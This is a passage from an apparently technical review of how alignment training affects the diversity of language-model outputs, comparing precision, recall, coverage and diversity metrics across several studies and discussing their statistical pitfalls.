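People wrote the WebText articles for many purposes, whereas a chat model learns to write like an assistant. A chat model might keep all of a base model's ideas and still score lower on recall because its tone is different. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) provides some evidence of such a difference. It compared models with human writing on several dimensions of style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall. Some texts from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 clustered at nearly the same point on two of the dimensions.

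But a change of tone can't be the whole explanation. If alignment training had only moved the outputs away from web writing, precision would have fallen along with recall, but it rose. The outputs seem to have narrowed towards one part of web writing, whether in style, content or both. Le Bronnec and colleagues' separate quality check doesn't resolve this, because it used GPT-3.5 in place of human readers, and a chat model may give higher ratings to the style of other chat models.

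In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) controlled for format more carefully and used newer models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Their reference was 2,650 human-written stories from Reddit, 50 for each of 53 writing prompts. For every human story, each model received the writing prompt and the story's first 20 tokens, and continued from there. The aligned models did this twice, once in the same plain-text format as the base models and once in their usual chat format.

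Precision rose and recall fell for the aligned models, as in the earlier study, despite a different embedding model and a temperature of 1. Diversity scores fell even when the aligned models had the same prompt as the base models, so the chat format can't account for the whole loss. It did contribute, since the aligned models' stories were usually less varied in the chat format. MAUVE also fell, which it had not done on WebText.

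This is stronger evidence than the WebText comparison, but the models are small, and an aligned model can write like an assistant even without the chat format. Precision and recall also pool all 53 prompts, so they don't show whether a model's coverage shrank a little on every prompt or a lot on a few.

Style matters less when the answers are facts. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a competition where a model has to list every correct answer to a factual query. Their base model scored 0.68, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.57. They attribute the gap to the models' weights, but the two models also had different prompts. "Recall" in this paper means retrieving facts from memory, not covering a distribution. Still, the base model did better, and a preference for informal human prose can't be the reason.

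### The stage with the largest effect

The developers of the OLMo models publish a copy after each stage of training, so Peeperkorn and colleagues could measure the stages separately. Recall fell much more with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little further effect. This may be because it came after DPO, which had already removed much of the variety that reinforcement learning could have reduced.

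The researchers also tried to restore variety without retraining. At each step, their method takes the tokens in the aligned model's 95% nucleus, averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the aligned and base models assign to each, and converts the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. If the aligned model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 50% each, the result is 75% and 25%. Recall rose for all five models, and precision held steady or improved slightly. The method can't use any token outside the aligned model's nucleus, so at least part of the lost range was still in the aligned models at low probability.

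### Why a higher temperature can lower recall

Raising the temperature often fails to bring back improbable outputs, and Verine and colleagues explain why. They measure recall at a point on the precision-recall curve with a small $\lambda$, because temperature doesn't change a model's support and so can't change recall measured as a share of the support. At this point, an acceptable output counts in full only if the model gives it at least $\lambda$ times its probability in the reference.

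Acceptable tokens are usually a small part of the vocabulary. Verine and colleagues estimated how small by using a strong model as a stand-in for the reference. Even at the most open step of a typical programming solution, 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the probability. For stories the figure was about 4%. At a very high temperature, most of the probability therefore goes to unacceptable tokens. They prove that

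$$\beta_\lambda \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{|\operatorname{Supp} P|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}$$

where $\beta_\lambda$ is recall, $|\operatorname{Supp} P|$ is the number of acceptable texts, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $L$ is the length of the text, $t$ is the temperature and $Z$ is the largest gap between the model's raw scores for any two tokens. As $t$ grows, the exponential approaches 1, which leaves the acceptable share of all possible texts, divided by $\lambda$. With 20 acceptable tokens out of 100 at each of ten steps, that share is about one in ten million.

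At moderate temperatures, two effects oppose each other, as a simplified version of their analysis illustrates. Suppose that 20 of 100 tokens are acceptable at every step, and the reference gives all acceptable texts equal weight. At the first step, the model gives ten of the acceptable tokens 9% probability each and the other ten 1% each. At every later step, it spreads 98% evenly over the acceptable tokens and 2% over the rest. The table gives recall at $\lambda = 0.5$.

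| Temperature | Neglected tokens at first step | Acceptable tokens at each later step | Recall with 1 later step | Recall with 10 later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 95% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 25% | 78% | 0.89 | 0.16 |

A higher temperature helps recall by making the neglected tokens more likely, but it also makes mistakes more likely at every later step. The benefit outweighs the harm over two tokens, but over eleven tokens recall barely rises before it falls sharply.

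Verine and colleagues found that recall also rose and then fell in a small model trained to multiply two-digit numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Some numbers were rare in its training data, and the task has few enough valid outputs to count exactly. For stories and competitive programming problems, recall improved little or not at all before it fell.

### When a higher temperature helps

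Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 widened coverage of human responses in all three of their tasks. For uses of everyday objects, average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the in-boundary rate fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The two results are compatible because Verine and colleagues also found that recall is lower at temperatures below 1, and the decline they describe usually begins above 1, outside the range that Yang and colleagues tested. Two of the three tasks also call for answers of only a few words, so mistakes have little chance to accumulate.

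The turning point can be much higher. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a base model made 100 attempts at each of a set of short programming problems. Coverage, here the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose with temperature to 91% at 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3.0. Coverage can stay high even when most attempts fail, because one success in 100 is enough. If only 5% of attempts at a problem succeed, the chance of at least one success is still over 99%. But at every temperature, the correct solutions were less varied in structure than those of a model trained for variety.

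A user who sees only one answer may get a failed one. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) likewise found that raising the temperature can improve coverage of valid outcomes while making a single answer worse. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking it not to repeat them was no more dependable. This raised coverage on evidence-search tasks but lowered it on software repair.

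### Training for recall

Verine and colleagues' own remedy is to train for recall first and lower the temperature afterwards if precision matters more. Ordinary next-token training gives every token in the training text the same weight in the loss. One of their alternatives, c-Div, changes the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar{Q}(x_l \mid x_{<l})^{\,1-\alpha} \log Q(x_l \mid x_{<l})\right]$$

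$Q$ is the model's probability for the token, and the bar means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 1.4$, a token to which the model gives 1% gets a weight of 6.3, and one to which it gives 50% gets 1.3, so training concentrates on tokens with low probability. An older method, GOLD, corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$ and gives more weight to tokens with high probability. Another of the paper's losses, λ-PR, ignores tokens whose probability is already above a set threshold.

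One study fine-tuned three models to write stories and compared the results with human stories. Llama-Alpaca, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to follow instructions, ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the other two at 1.

| Model | Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | Ordinary | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Olmo 1B | GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Olmo 1B | c-Div | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| Olmo 1B | λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% |
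| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 77.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | λ-PR | 59.9% | 19.0% |
| Llama-Alpaca | Ordinary | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-Alpaca | λ-PR | 57.1% | 26.9% |

λ-PR raised recall for all three models, but only Olmo 1B kept its precision. MAUVE would have missed even that improvement, because it gave the ordinary Olmo model the highest score. The new losses were also less stable in training. They are for learning from example texts, and Verine and colleagues didn't test whether they protect a model's range during later preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

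The results for code need more caution. Here, precision is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and recall is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts solves it, minus precision. By these definitions, reinforcement learning on feedback from running the code raised the precision of Llama 3.1 models and lowered their recall. But recall defined by subtraction can fall because a model gets better at first attempts. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 40% for one attempt and from 60% to 65% for 100 attempts, recall drops from 40% to 25%, although the model solves more problems.

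Recall can also rise while precision falls. On a set of simple Python problems, c-Div raised Olmo 1B's recall from 36.6% to 46.1% but lowered its precision from 42.0% to 30.1%. The sum of the two is the share of problems solved within 100 attempts, which fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. For Llama-Alpaca, this share rose from 47.8% to 51.6%, so in that case higher recall did mean that the model could solve more problems.

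## How these metrics can mislead

A recall or coverage score can fall when a model has kept its full range of outputs, and it can stay level or rise after the model has lost much of that range. The causes include the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the number of samples, and how the embedding represents similarity between texts. Most of the evidence comes from images and artificial data, where researchers can know the correct score in advance.

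### Tests with known answers

In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics on simple artificial distributions. The pairs included precision and recall, density and coverage, and Park and Kim's probabilistic precision and recall. They decided before each check how a sound metric should behave, and a program scored every metric against 30 criteria. No metric met more than 18 of them. Recall met 9 and coverage met 13.

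The table shows the checks that matter most for lost variety, and whether three of the metrics behaved as they should.

| Check | What the score should do | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops nine of ten groups, one at a time | Fall | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same nine groups shrink together | Fall before they vanish | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Tightly packed outputs gradually spread out | Rise until the spread matches the reference | Pass | Fail | Pass |
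| One broad group replaces two separate ones | Stay level or clearly fall | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The model differs greatly in one dimension and matches in all others | Stay low | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both samples grow from 100 to 10,000 points | Settle by 1,000 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Recall's failure on the second check is serious because alignment training is more likely to make unusual answers rarer than to remove them. Naeem and colleagues found the same weakness earlier.

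The failure with one differing dimension occurs because distance combines variation from every dimension, which can hide a large difference in one. In this check, the model's outputs are six standard deviations from the reference in one dimension. With one other dimension, two reference points are typically 2 apart, while a reference point and an output are typically 6.3 apart. With 1,000 other dimensions, these distances are 44.7 and 45.1. If an embedding records a text's stance in only a few of its hundreds of numbers, a change of stance could be hidden in the same way.

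Some of the failures are open to dispute. Coverage failed another check because its score fell when the model added invented groups to the real ones. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, argue that the score should fall in that case, because the total number of outputs stayed the same and fewer were left for the real groups. When they reran the checks, seven results changed because the original program had not fixed its random seed, so a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence.

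Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect metric can be useful and that real data is more complicated than their test distributions. But they argue that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of these problems may occur together. Their results don't overturn the finding that recall falls after alignment training, because recall moved in the right direction when outputs were tightly packed. However, Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing metric can show whether a single model is good or bad in absolute terms.

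### Clipped density and coverage

Salvy and colleagues tried to design metrics whose scores people could interpret directly. Clipped density caps each neighbourhood's radius at the median and each output's score at 1, however many neighbourhoods the output falls in. It then divides the average score by the score that the reference points get when compared with one another.

In the earlier example on a line, the neighbourhood around the isolated reference point at 10 shrinks, so the stray output at 5 scores 0. The other three outputs score 1 each, so the four outputs average 0.75. Dividing this by the reference points' average of 0.8 gives a clipped density of 0.94, compared with an ordinary density of 1.75.

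One image generator had a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but a clipped density of 0.00. Four odd photographs, including one of a toy ship on a stand, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images in their neighbourhoods.

Clipped coverage counts how many outputs fall in each reference point's neighbourhood. If $c_i$ is that number for reference point $i$, the score before calibration is

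$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(1, \frac{c_i}{k}\right)$$

A reference point now needs $k$ nearby outputs, instead of one, for full credit. Salvy and colleagues then adjust the score so that it averages 0.7 when 30% of the outputs are junk and the rest come from the reference distribution.

Clipped coverage does not limit the radii, so isolated reference points still have large neighbourhoods. A stray output that falls in one can still add partial credit for an unusual answer that the model never gives.

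Clipped coverage can fall when rare outputs are missing, but sampling noise can hide small losses. Salvy and colleagues added up to 2,500 pictures of trucks to a reference set of 20,000 other images, while the generated set contained no trucks. Clipped coverage fell as the number of trucks grew. With 50,000 images in each set, the standard deviation of clipped coverage was about 0.008, and it was inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If text behaves similarly, the standard deviation with 4,000 texts would be about 0.03. Losing a style that makes up 1% of the reference would lower the score by only about 0.01.

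### Hubs in high dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Other points, called antihubs, are never among another point's nearest neighbours. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) found both in all 17 combinations of dataset and embedding it examined, 16 for images and one for music. Even in the least affected image embedding, the top 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared. In the worst case, 31% never appeared.

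An idealised example shows how hubs arise. If 1,000 reference points are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in 64 dimensions, each point is about 8 units from the centre. Two points are typically 11.3 units apart, and even a point's fifth-nearest neighbour is usually about 9 units away. An output at the centre is therefore closer to each reference point than nearly all the other reference points are.

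A model that produced only this central output would have a coverage close to 1 with $k=5$, because the output would fall in nearly every neighbourhood. Its density would be close to 1,000/5, or 200. Räisä and colleagues found densities around 200 in two of their high-dimensional checks. Recall would be close to 0, because identical outputs have neighbourhoods of radius zero. A large gap between coverage and recall is therefore a useful warning. In text, the nearest equivalent may be a bland response that has a little in common with everything.

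*GICDM* includes a test that resembles alignment training. A setting called classifier-free guidance makes an image generator favour typical images and reduces variety, so coverage should fall. Clipped coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.83, but after a correction for hubs it fell from 0.79 to 0.55. An earlier paper by the same researchers had attributed the rise to fuller coverage of typical images. The corrected figures suggest that much of it was an artefact. Without such a correction, an evaluator could conclude that alignment training had widened a model's range when the training had narrowed it.

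The correction stretches distances in crowded regions and shrinks them in sparse ones. If $\mu_i$ is the average distance from reference point $i$ to its nearest neighbours, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of all the $\mu_i$, the new distance between two reference points is

$$d'_{ij} = d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar{\mu}}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}}$$

The program repeats this ten times, after which the points are about equally crowded. It then rescales each output's distances using only the reference points around that output. With this correction, clipped density met 23 of Räisä and colleagues' criteria and clipped coverage met 22, compared with 18 each without it.

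The method also discards outputs whose rescaling doesn't fit their surroundings. It sets the limit so that 5% of the reference points would exceed it, and applies this test at two neighbourhood sizes. Even a perfect model would therefore lose at least 5% of its outputs, and these could well be the unusual ones that matter when studying lost variety.

There is less evidence about hubs in text. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found them in word and text embeddings. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) embedded real search queries with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model from the weather example, and found that a search program passed through some points far more often than others. Neither result shows how much hubs distort coverage for language models. The geometry is the same for any kind of data, but the size of the effect depends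 on the embedding and the texts. Evaluators therefore need to measure it on their own data.

### When more samples stop changing the score

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, tested metrics on real photographs instead of generated images, so that image quality could not affect the results. They compared sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 photographs with a reference set of 10,000. Recall barely changed (0.52, 0.49 and 0.50), even though the largest set must have included closer matches for many reference photographs.

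Vashist and colleagues attribute this saturation to oversized neighbourhoods. Another reason is that the neighbourhoods shrink as the photographs become more closely packed, so together they cover about the same region as before.

Whether a score should keep rising with more samples depends on what it is meant to measure. Räisä and colleagues want a score to settle as the number of samples grows, while Vashist and colleagues want it to keep improving. If recall is supposed to describe a model's output distribution, drawing more samples from the same model shouldn't change it. If an evaluator wants to know whether a particular batch of outputs contains something for everyone, a larger batch should score higher.

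Other tests in the paper show clearer faults. The photographs came from 1,000 categories, and Vashist and colleagues gradually raised the combined share of 100 of them from 10% to 90%. Recall should have fallen or stayed level, but it rose from 0.71 to 0.74. When they removed the other 900 categories, recall fell only to 0.36, even though just about a tenth of the reference photographs belonged to the remaining categories.

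Recall dropped to exactly 0 when the set of 50,000 images contained five copies each of 10,000 photographs. With $k=3$, each photograph's nearest neighbours were its own copies, so its neighbourhood had a radius of zero. Language models often repeat short answers word for word. If a model answers "navy" four times, those answers can match only a reference answer with exactly the same embedding. Recall may then make a loss of range look worse than it is.

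Vashist and colleagues propose replacing neighbourhoods with plain distances. Their version of coverage, based on a measure called Chamfer distance, is the average distance from each reference point to the nearest output:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \|x_i - y_j\|$$

A lower average distance is better. In the example on a line, the average is 1.68 with the stray output at 5, 0.68 if that output moves to match the isolated reference point at 10, and 2.36 if the model never produces that output. Producing the rare answer gets the best score, and the stray output gets some credit because it is closer to that answer than the other outputs are. In the test with 1,000 categories, the distance rose from 10.09 to 11.14 as the photographs became concentrated in 100 categories, correctly showing a loss.

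However, a distance of 1.68 can't be read as a proportion, and well over half of it comes from the single reference point at 10. Hubs can also distort this measure. In the 64-dimensional example, a completely collapsed model that only repeats the central output scores better than 1,000 fresh samples from the reference distribution, with an average distance of about 8 compared with about 8.6.

### Which differences the embedding counts

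All these metrics treat two texts as alike if their embeddings are close. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether embeddings distinguish opposing opinions. It used statements people had written for surveys and online discussions on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each statement. One kept most of the words but reversed the opinion, and the other kept the opinion but changed the words. An embedding passed if it placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original than the version with the opposite opinion.

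The table gives results for 875 such cases. It also shows how often each embedding predicted which of two existing statements a participant would prefer, by choosing the one closer to their own. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

| Embedding | Existing statements | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
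| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

In one case, the original statement was that something should be legal and that religion had no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reversed the opinion, but the new statement still had a similarity of 0.87 to the original under sentence-T5-XL. A reworded statement that agreed with the original scored only 0.82. With a neighbourhood cutoff of 0.85, the opposite opinion would count as a match and the agreeing one would not, so a model that argued only one side could appear to cover both.

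The rewritten statements are a worst case, because people who disagree usually choose different words. On the discussion platforms, participants approved of the most similar fifth of statements 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. But the wording can be close even in ordinary debates, and *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) found high text similarity between opposing opinions in many of its datasets. Alignment training could make this worse by teaching a model to express every position in the same measured tone.

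Blair and colleagues got better results by training an embedding on rewritten statements of this kind. When they had participants' votes on a topic, a simpler method worked better, which was to keep only the few directions in the embedding that best predict the votes. In the example about religion, the similarity of the opposing statement fell to −0.74 and that of the agreeing one rose to 0.99.

Blair and colleagues' method deliberately ignores wording and style. An evaluator studying tone or dialect needs an embedding that captures those features instead, so no single embedding is likely to suit both purposes. Blair and colleagues tested only stance, but the same kind of test would work for dialect. The evaluator could make two versions of a text, one in another dialect and one with different content in the same dialect, and check which the embedding places closer to the original. Human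 readers can also check a sample of the matches.

### How many samples a rare answer needs

Even a perfect embedding can't detect an answer that never appears in the sample. If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Answer D makes up 2.5% of the filtered distribution in the earlier example, so 16 samples miss it about 67% of the time.

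If an answer never appears in $n$ samples, the evaluator can only put an upper limit on its probability $p$. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives the limit at 95% confidence, which is close to $3/n$ unless $n$ is very small. The limit is about 17% after 16 samples, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000.

Unequal sample sizes can make alignment appear to reduce the range of outputs when it doesn't. Suppose two models have the same output distribution, with 40 answers that each have a 2.5% probability. An evaluator who draws 100 samples from one model and 16 from the other will find about 92% of the answers in the first and 33% in the second.

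Even with equal sample sizes, chance alone can make the aligned model seem to have lost an answer. If both models give D 2.5% of the time and the evaluator draws 100 samples from each, there is a 7% chance that D will appear in the base model's sample but not in the aligned model's. An evaluator who looks for 50 answers this rare should expect three or four such false alarms.

Pooling prompts helps if the evaluator can recognise the same kind of output across them. If none of 800 responses, 16 to each of 50 prompts, uses a particular dialect, its average rate across the prompts is probably below about 0.4%. The limit for any one prompt is still 17%, because each has only 16 responses. Labelling errors also matter at such low rates. A classifier that wrongly detects the dialect in 1% of texts would report about eight cases among the 800 responses even if there were none.

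### What to report with a score

A coverage score means little without the number of outputs, the number of reference texts and the neighbourhood size. Vashist and colleagues measured 10,000 images from one generator using several neighbourhood sizes. The last column uses the earlier formula for two identical distributions.

| $k$ | Generator's coverage | Expected coverage of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
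| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score doubles as $k$ grows, but the generator matches a perfect model at every $k$, so the increase does not reflect its range. For recall, the baseline has to come from data, such as the held-out human texts Yang and colleagues used. When the base model is the reference, the baseline can be a second batch of its own acceptable outputs. Either baseline should have the same number of texts per prompt as the aligned model, and the evaluator should filter all the texts in the same way.

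The comparison is more convincing if it holds across several neighbourhood sizes and at least two embeddings that respond to different features of the text. If a loss appears with a style-sensitive embedding but not with one trained on opinions, the model may have lost variety in style rather than in opinion. Reporting only the embedding with the largest gap would hide this difference.

Error bars should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of texts. The human stories in Peeperkorn and colleagues' study, for example, came from only 53 writing prompts, and stories written for the same prompt tend to be alike. Resampling whole prompts and recalculating the score each time shows how much the result depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

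An evaluator can test the whole measurement procedure by deliberately removing a known amount of variety from a set of texts. For example, they could take a held-back set of human texts, replace every text in one dialect with other human texts, and score the set again. If the score doesn't fall by more than its error bar, they can't use it to show that an aligned model has kept the dialect.

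## Separating the removal of bad outputs from the loss of good ones

Many studies of alignment lack the reference collection that precision and recall require, so they rely on diversity scores, which measure only how much a model's outputs differ from one another. These scores usually fall after alignment training, but researchers disagree about what the fall means, because a model's outputs also become less varied when it stops making mistakes.

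### Three common diversity scores

The simplest score, the distinct n-gram score, measures how much wording repeats. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-grams. The earlier sentences about the weather and the stadium contain 14 words, and only "the" appears twice, so their single-word score is 13/14, or 0.93.

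Longer texts get lower scores because common words recur. Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for this. It divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number that would be expected if someone drew the same total, $T$, at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a total of 10,000, the expected number is about 9,516. The final score averages over runs of one to five tokens.

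Neither version considers meaning. The two weather remarks have no words in common, so they count as completely different. The mean pairwise embedding distance avoids this by comparing embeddings. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, it is

$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where the cosine is the similarity between two embeddings. The three sentences have similarities of 0.666, 0.105 and 0.141, which average 0.304, so the mean distance is 0.696.

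The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The calculation divides the $K \times K$ table of similarities by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are $K$ numbers that add up to one. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Identical outputs score 1, and $K$ unrelated outputs score $K$. The eigenvalues for the three sentences are 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, which give a score of 2.5, so the two weather remarks count as roughly one and a half sentences. Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between this score and the mean distance is not independent confirmation, because both use the same similarities.

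Scores for variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. In a story-writing task, one Olmo 3 model used more varied language after alignment training but told more similar stories. Its corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Why the scores fall when errors disappear

In the earlier example with answers A to D, 20% of the base model's responses were unacceptable. Suppose these responses consist of ten different errors, each with a probability of 2%, and that any two different answers count as unrelated. The table shows the scores that very large samples would give.

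| Score | Base model | Filtered distribution | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Vendi score | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Filtering removes only errors, but it cuts the effective number of answers by more than half. An evaluator who compared the base model with the collapsed model would see that number fall from 5.6 to 1.2 and couldn't tell that most of the drop was harmless.

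In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped the answers by their overlap in wording. All the answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% with the base model. These figures don't distinguish a model that keeps giving the right answer from one that keeps repeating a misconception, because both would produce a single group. The share of questions with a single group also depends on the grouping method. In Liu's main test, it was 40% using word pairs and 79% using embeddings.

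### Longer answers that give both sides

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control and longer, more comprehensive answers explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial subjects and 50 open-ended questions, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" They also tested the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three example exchanges. They sampled five answers to every question from each setup.

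The table gives results for the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 rated helpfulness. The overlap between two answers is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both, after removing word endings and common words such as "the".

| Setup | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Overlap between answers | Length relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Base model with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
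| Chat model | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |

Answers became more helpful, longer and more alike. Some of this happened with the example prompt alone, which didn't change the model's weights.

Lake and colleagues checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful by comparing its answers with the base model's answers to the same questions. They measured how much of each base answer the chat answer covered, first with the same word overlap and then by having GPT-4 rate the coverage of information from 1 to 5. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. On both measures, the base answers that were covered least tended to be unhelpful, and the chat answers generally covered the helpful ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model loses little high-quality information.

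The word-overlap test is weak evidence for this. If a chat answer contains 200 different words, including all 50 words of a base answer, the overlap is only 0.25 even though nothing is missing. A longer base answer can score higher, so if longer answers are also more helpful, length alone could produce some of the pattern. GPT-4's coverage ratings don't have this problem, but GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, so if it undervalues unusual answers, losing good ones would look like removing bad ones. The sample is also small. A view that appears in 10% of the base model's answers has a 59% chance of being absent from all five samples.

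The stance test supports the second part of the explanation. GPT-4 labelled each answer to the yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model was also more likely to take the same stance in all five answers. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, with different views in different answers, to Overton pluralism, with several views in one answer. A diversity score that compares whole answers would record only a loss, even though most answers now present both sides.

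The labels leave out details that determine whether readers are better off. An answer labelled "both" might give one side three paragraphs and the other a dismissive sentence. It might also omit a third position. And the explanation works only for outputs that can be combined, such as opinions in an essay. A story can't have three different plots without becoming a different kind of story.

Lake and colleagues then tested whether the chat model's answers contain anything that the base model could not produce. In their most effective setup, they gave the base model example answers from the chat model and a summary of the chat answer it was meant to match. On the open-ended questions, the best of five base answers had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, while two chat answers had an average overlap of 0.34. This suggests that the base model could produce answers like the chat model's.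 However, the test favors the base model because it compares a best-of-five score with an average and supplies a summary of the target. It also doesn't show how often the base model would give such an answer without help.

### Counting only the outputs that pass

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure diversity only among outputs that pass a quality test. Their effective semantic diversity for $K$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_K$ is

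$$\frac{\left|\{S(y_i) : V(y_i) = 1\}\right|}{K}$$

Here $V(y_i)$ is 1 if an output is valid, and $S(y_i)$ is its meaning. The numerator is the number of different meanings among the valid outputs. If a model writes 32 programs, and the 20 valid ones do 8 different things between them, it scores 8/32, or 0.25.

Computer programs suit this measure because a computer can check both validity and meaning. Shypula and colleagues took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal from each. One prompt, for instance, describes sets of four real numbers and asks only for a function that processes them. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results for every test input.

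They compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of preference tuning (DPO and reinforcement learning) in standard deviations. The middle column does not account for quality and is based on embeddings for code and a language model's similarity ratings for stories.

| Comparison | Diversity of all outputs | Effective semantic diversity |
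|---|---|---|
| Code: base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Code: supervised to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| Stories: base to preference-tuned | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Stories: supervised to preference-tuned | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Preference-tuned models produced less varied outputs overall but more variety among the valid outputs from a fixed number of attempts. The extra variety came from having many more valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than supervised ones, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations.

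The test for code is easy to pass. A function that returns the number of items in a list counts as valid, and so does one that computes something interesting. That may be enough for someone generating large amounts of practice code, but "valid" is a much weaker standard here than "good".

Stories have no equivalent of running the code, so GPT-4.1 mini rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective distance between two stories is

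$$V(y_i)\, V(y_j)\, \big(1 - \text{Sim}(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

Quality enters this formula twice. Two poor but very different stories, each with quality 0.3 and with a similarity of 0.3, score 0.06. Two good but similar stories, each with quality 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.75, score 0.20. The better pair scores more than three times as high despite being much less varied. A formula that gives quality less weight would also be reasonable.

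The next table gives average scores out of 100 for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

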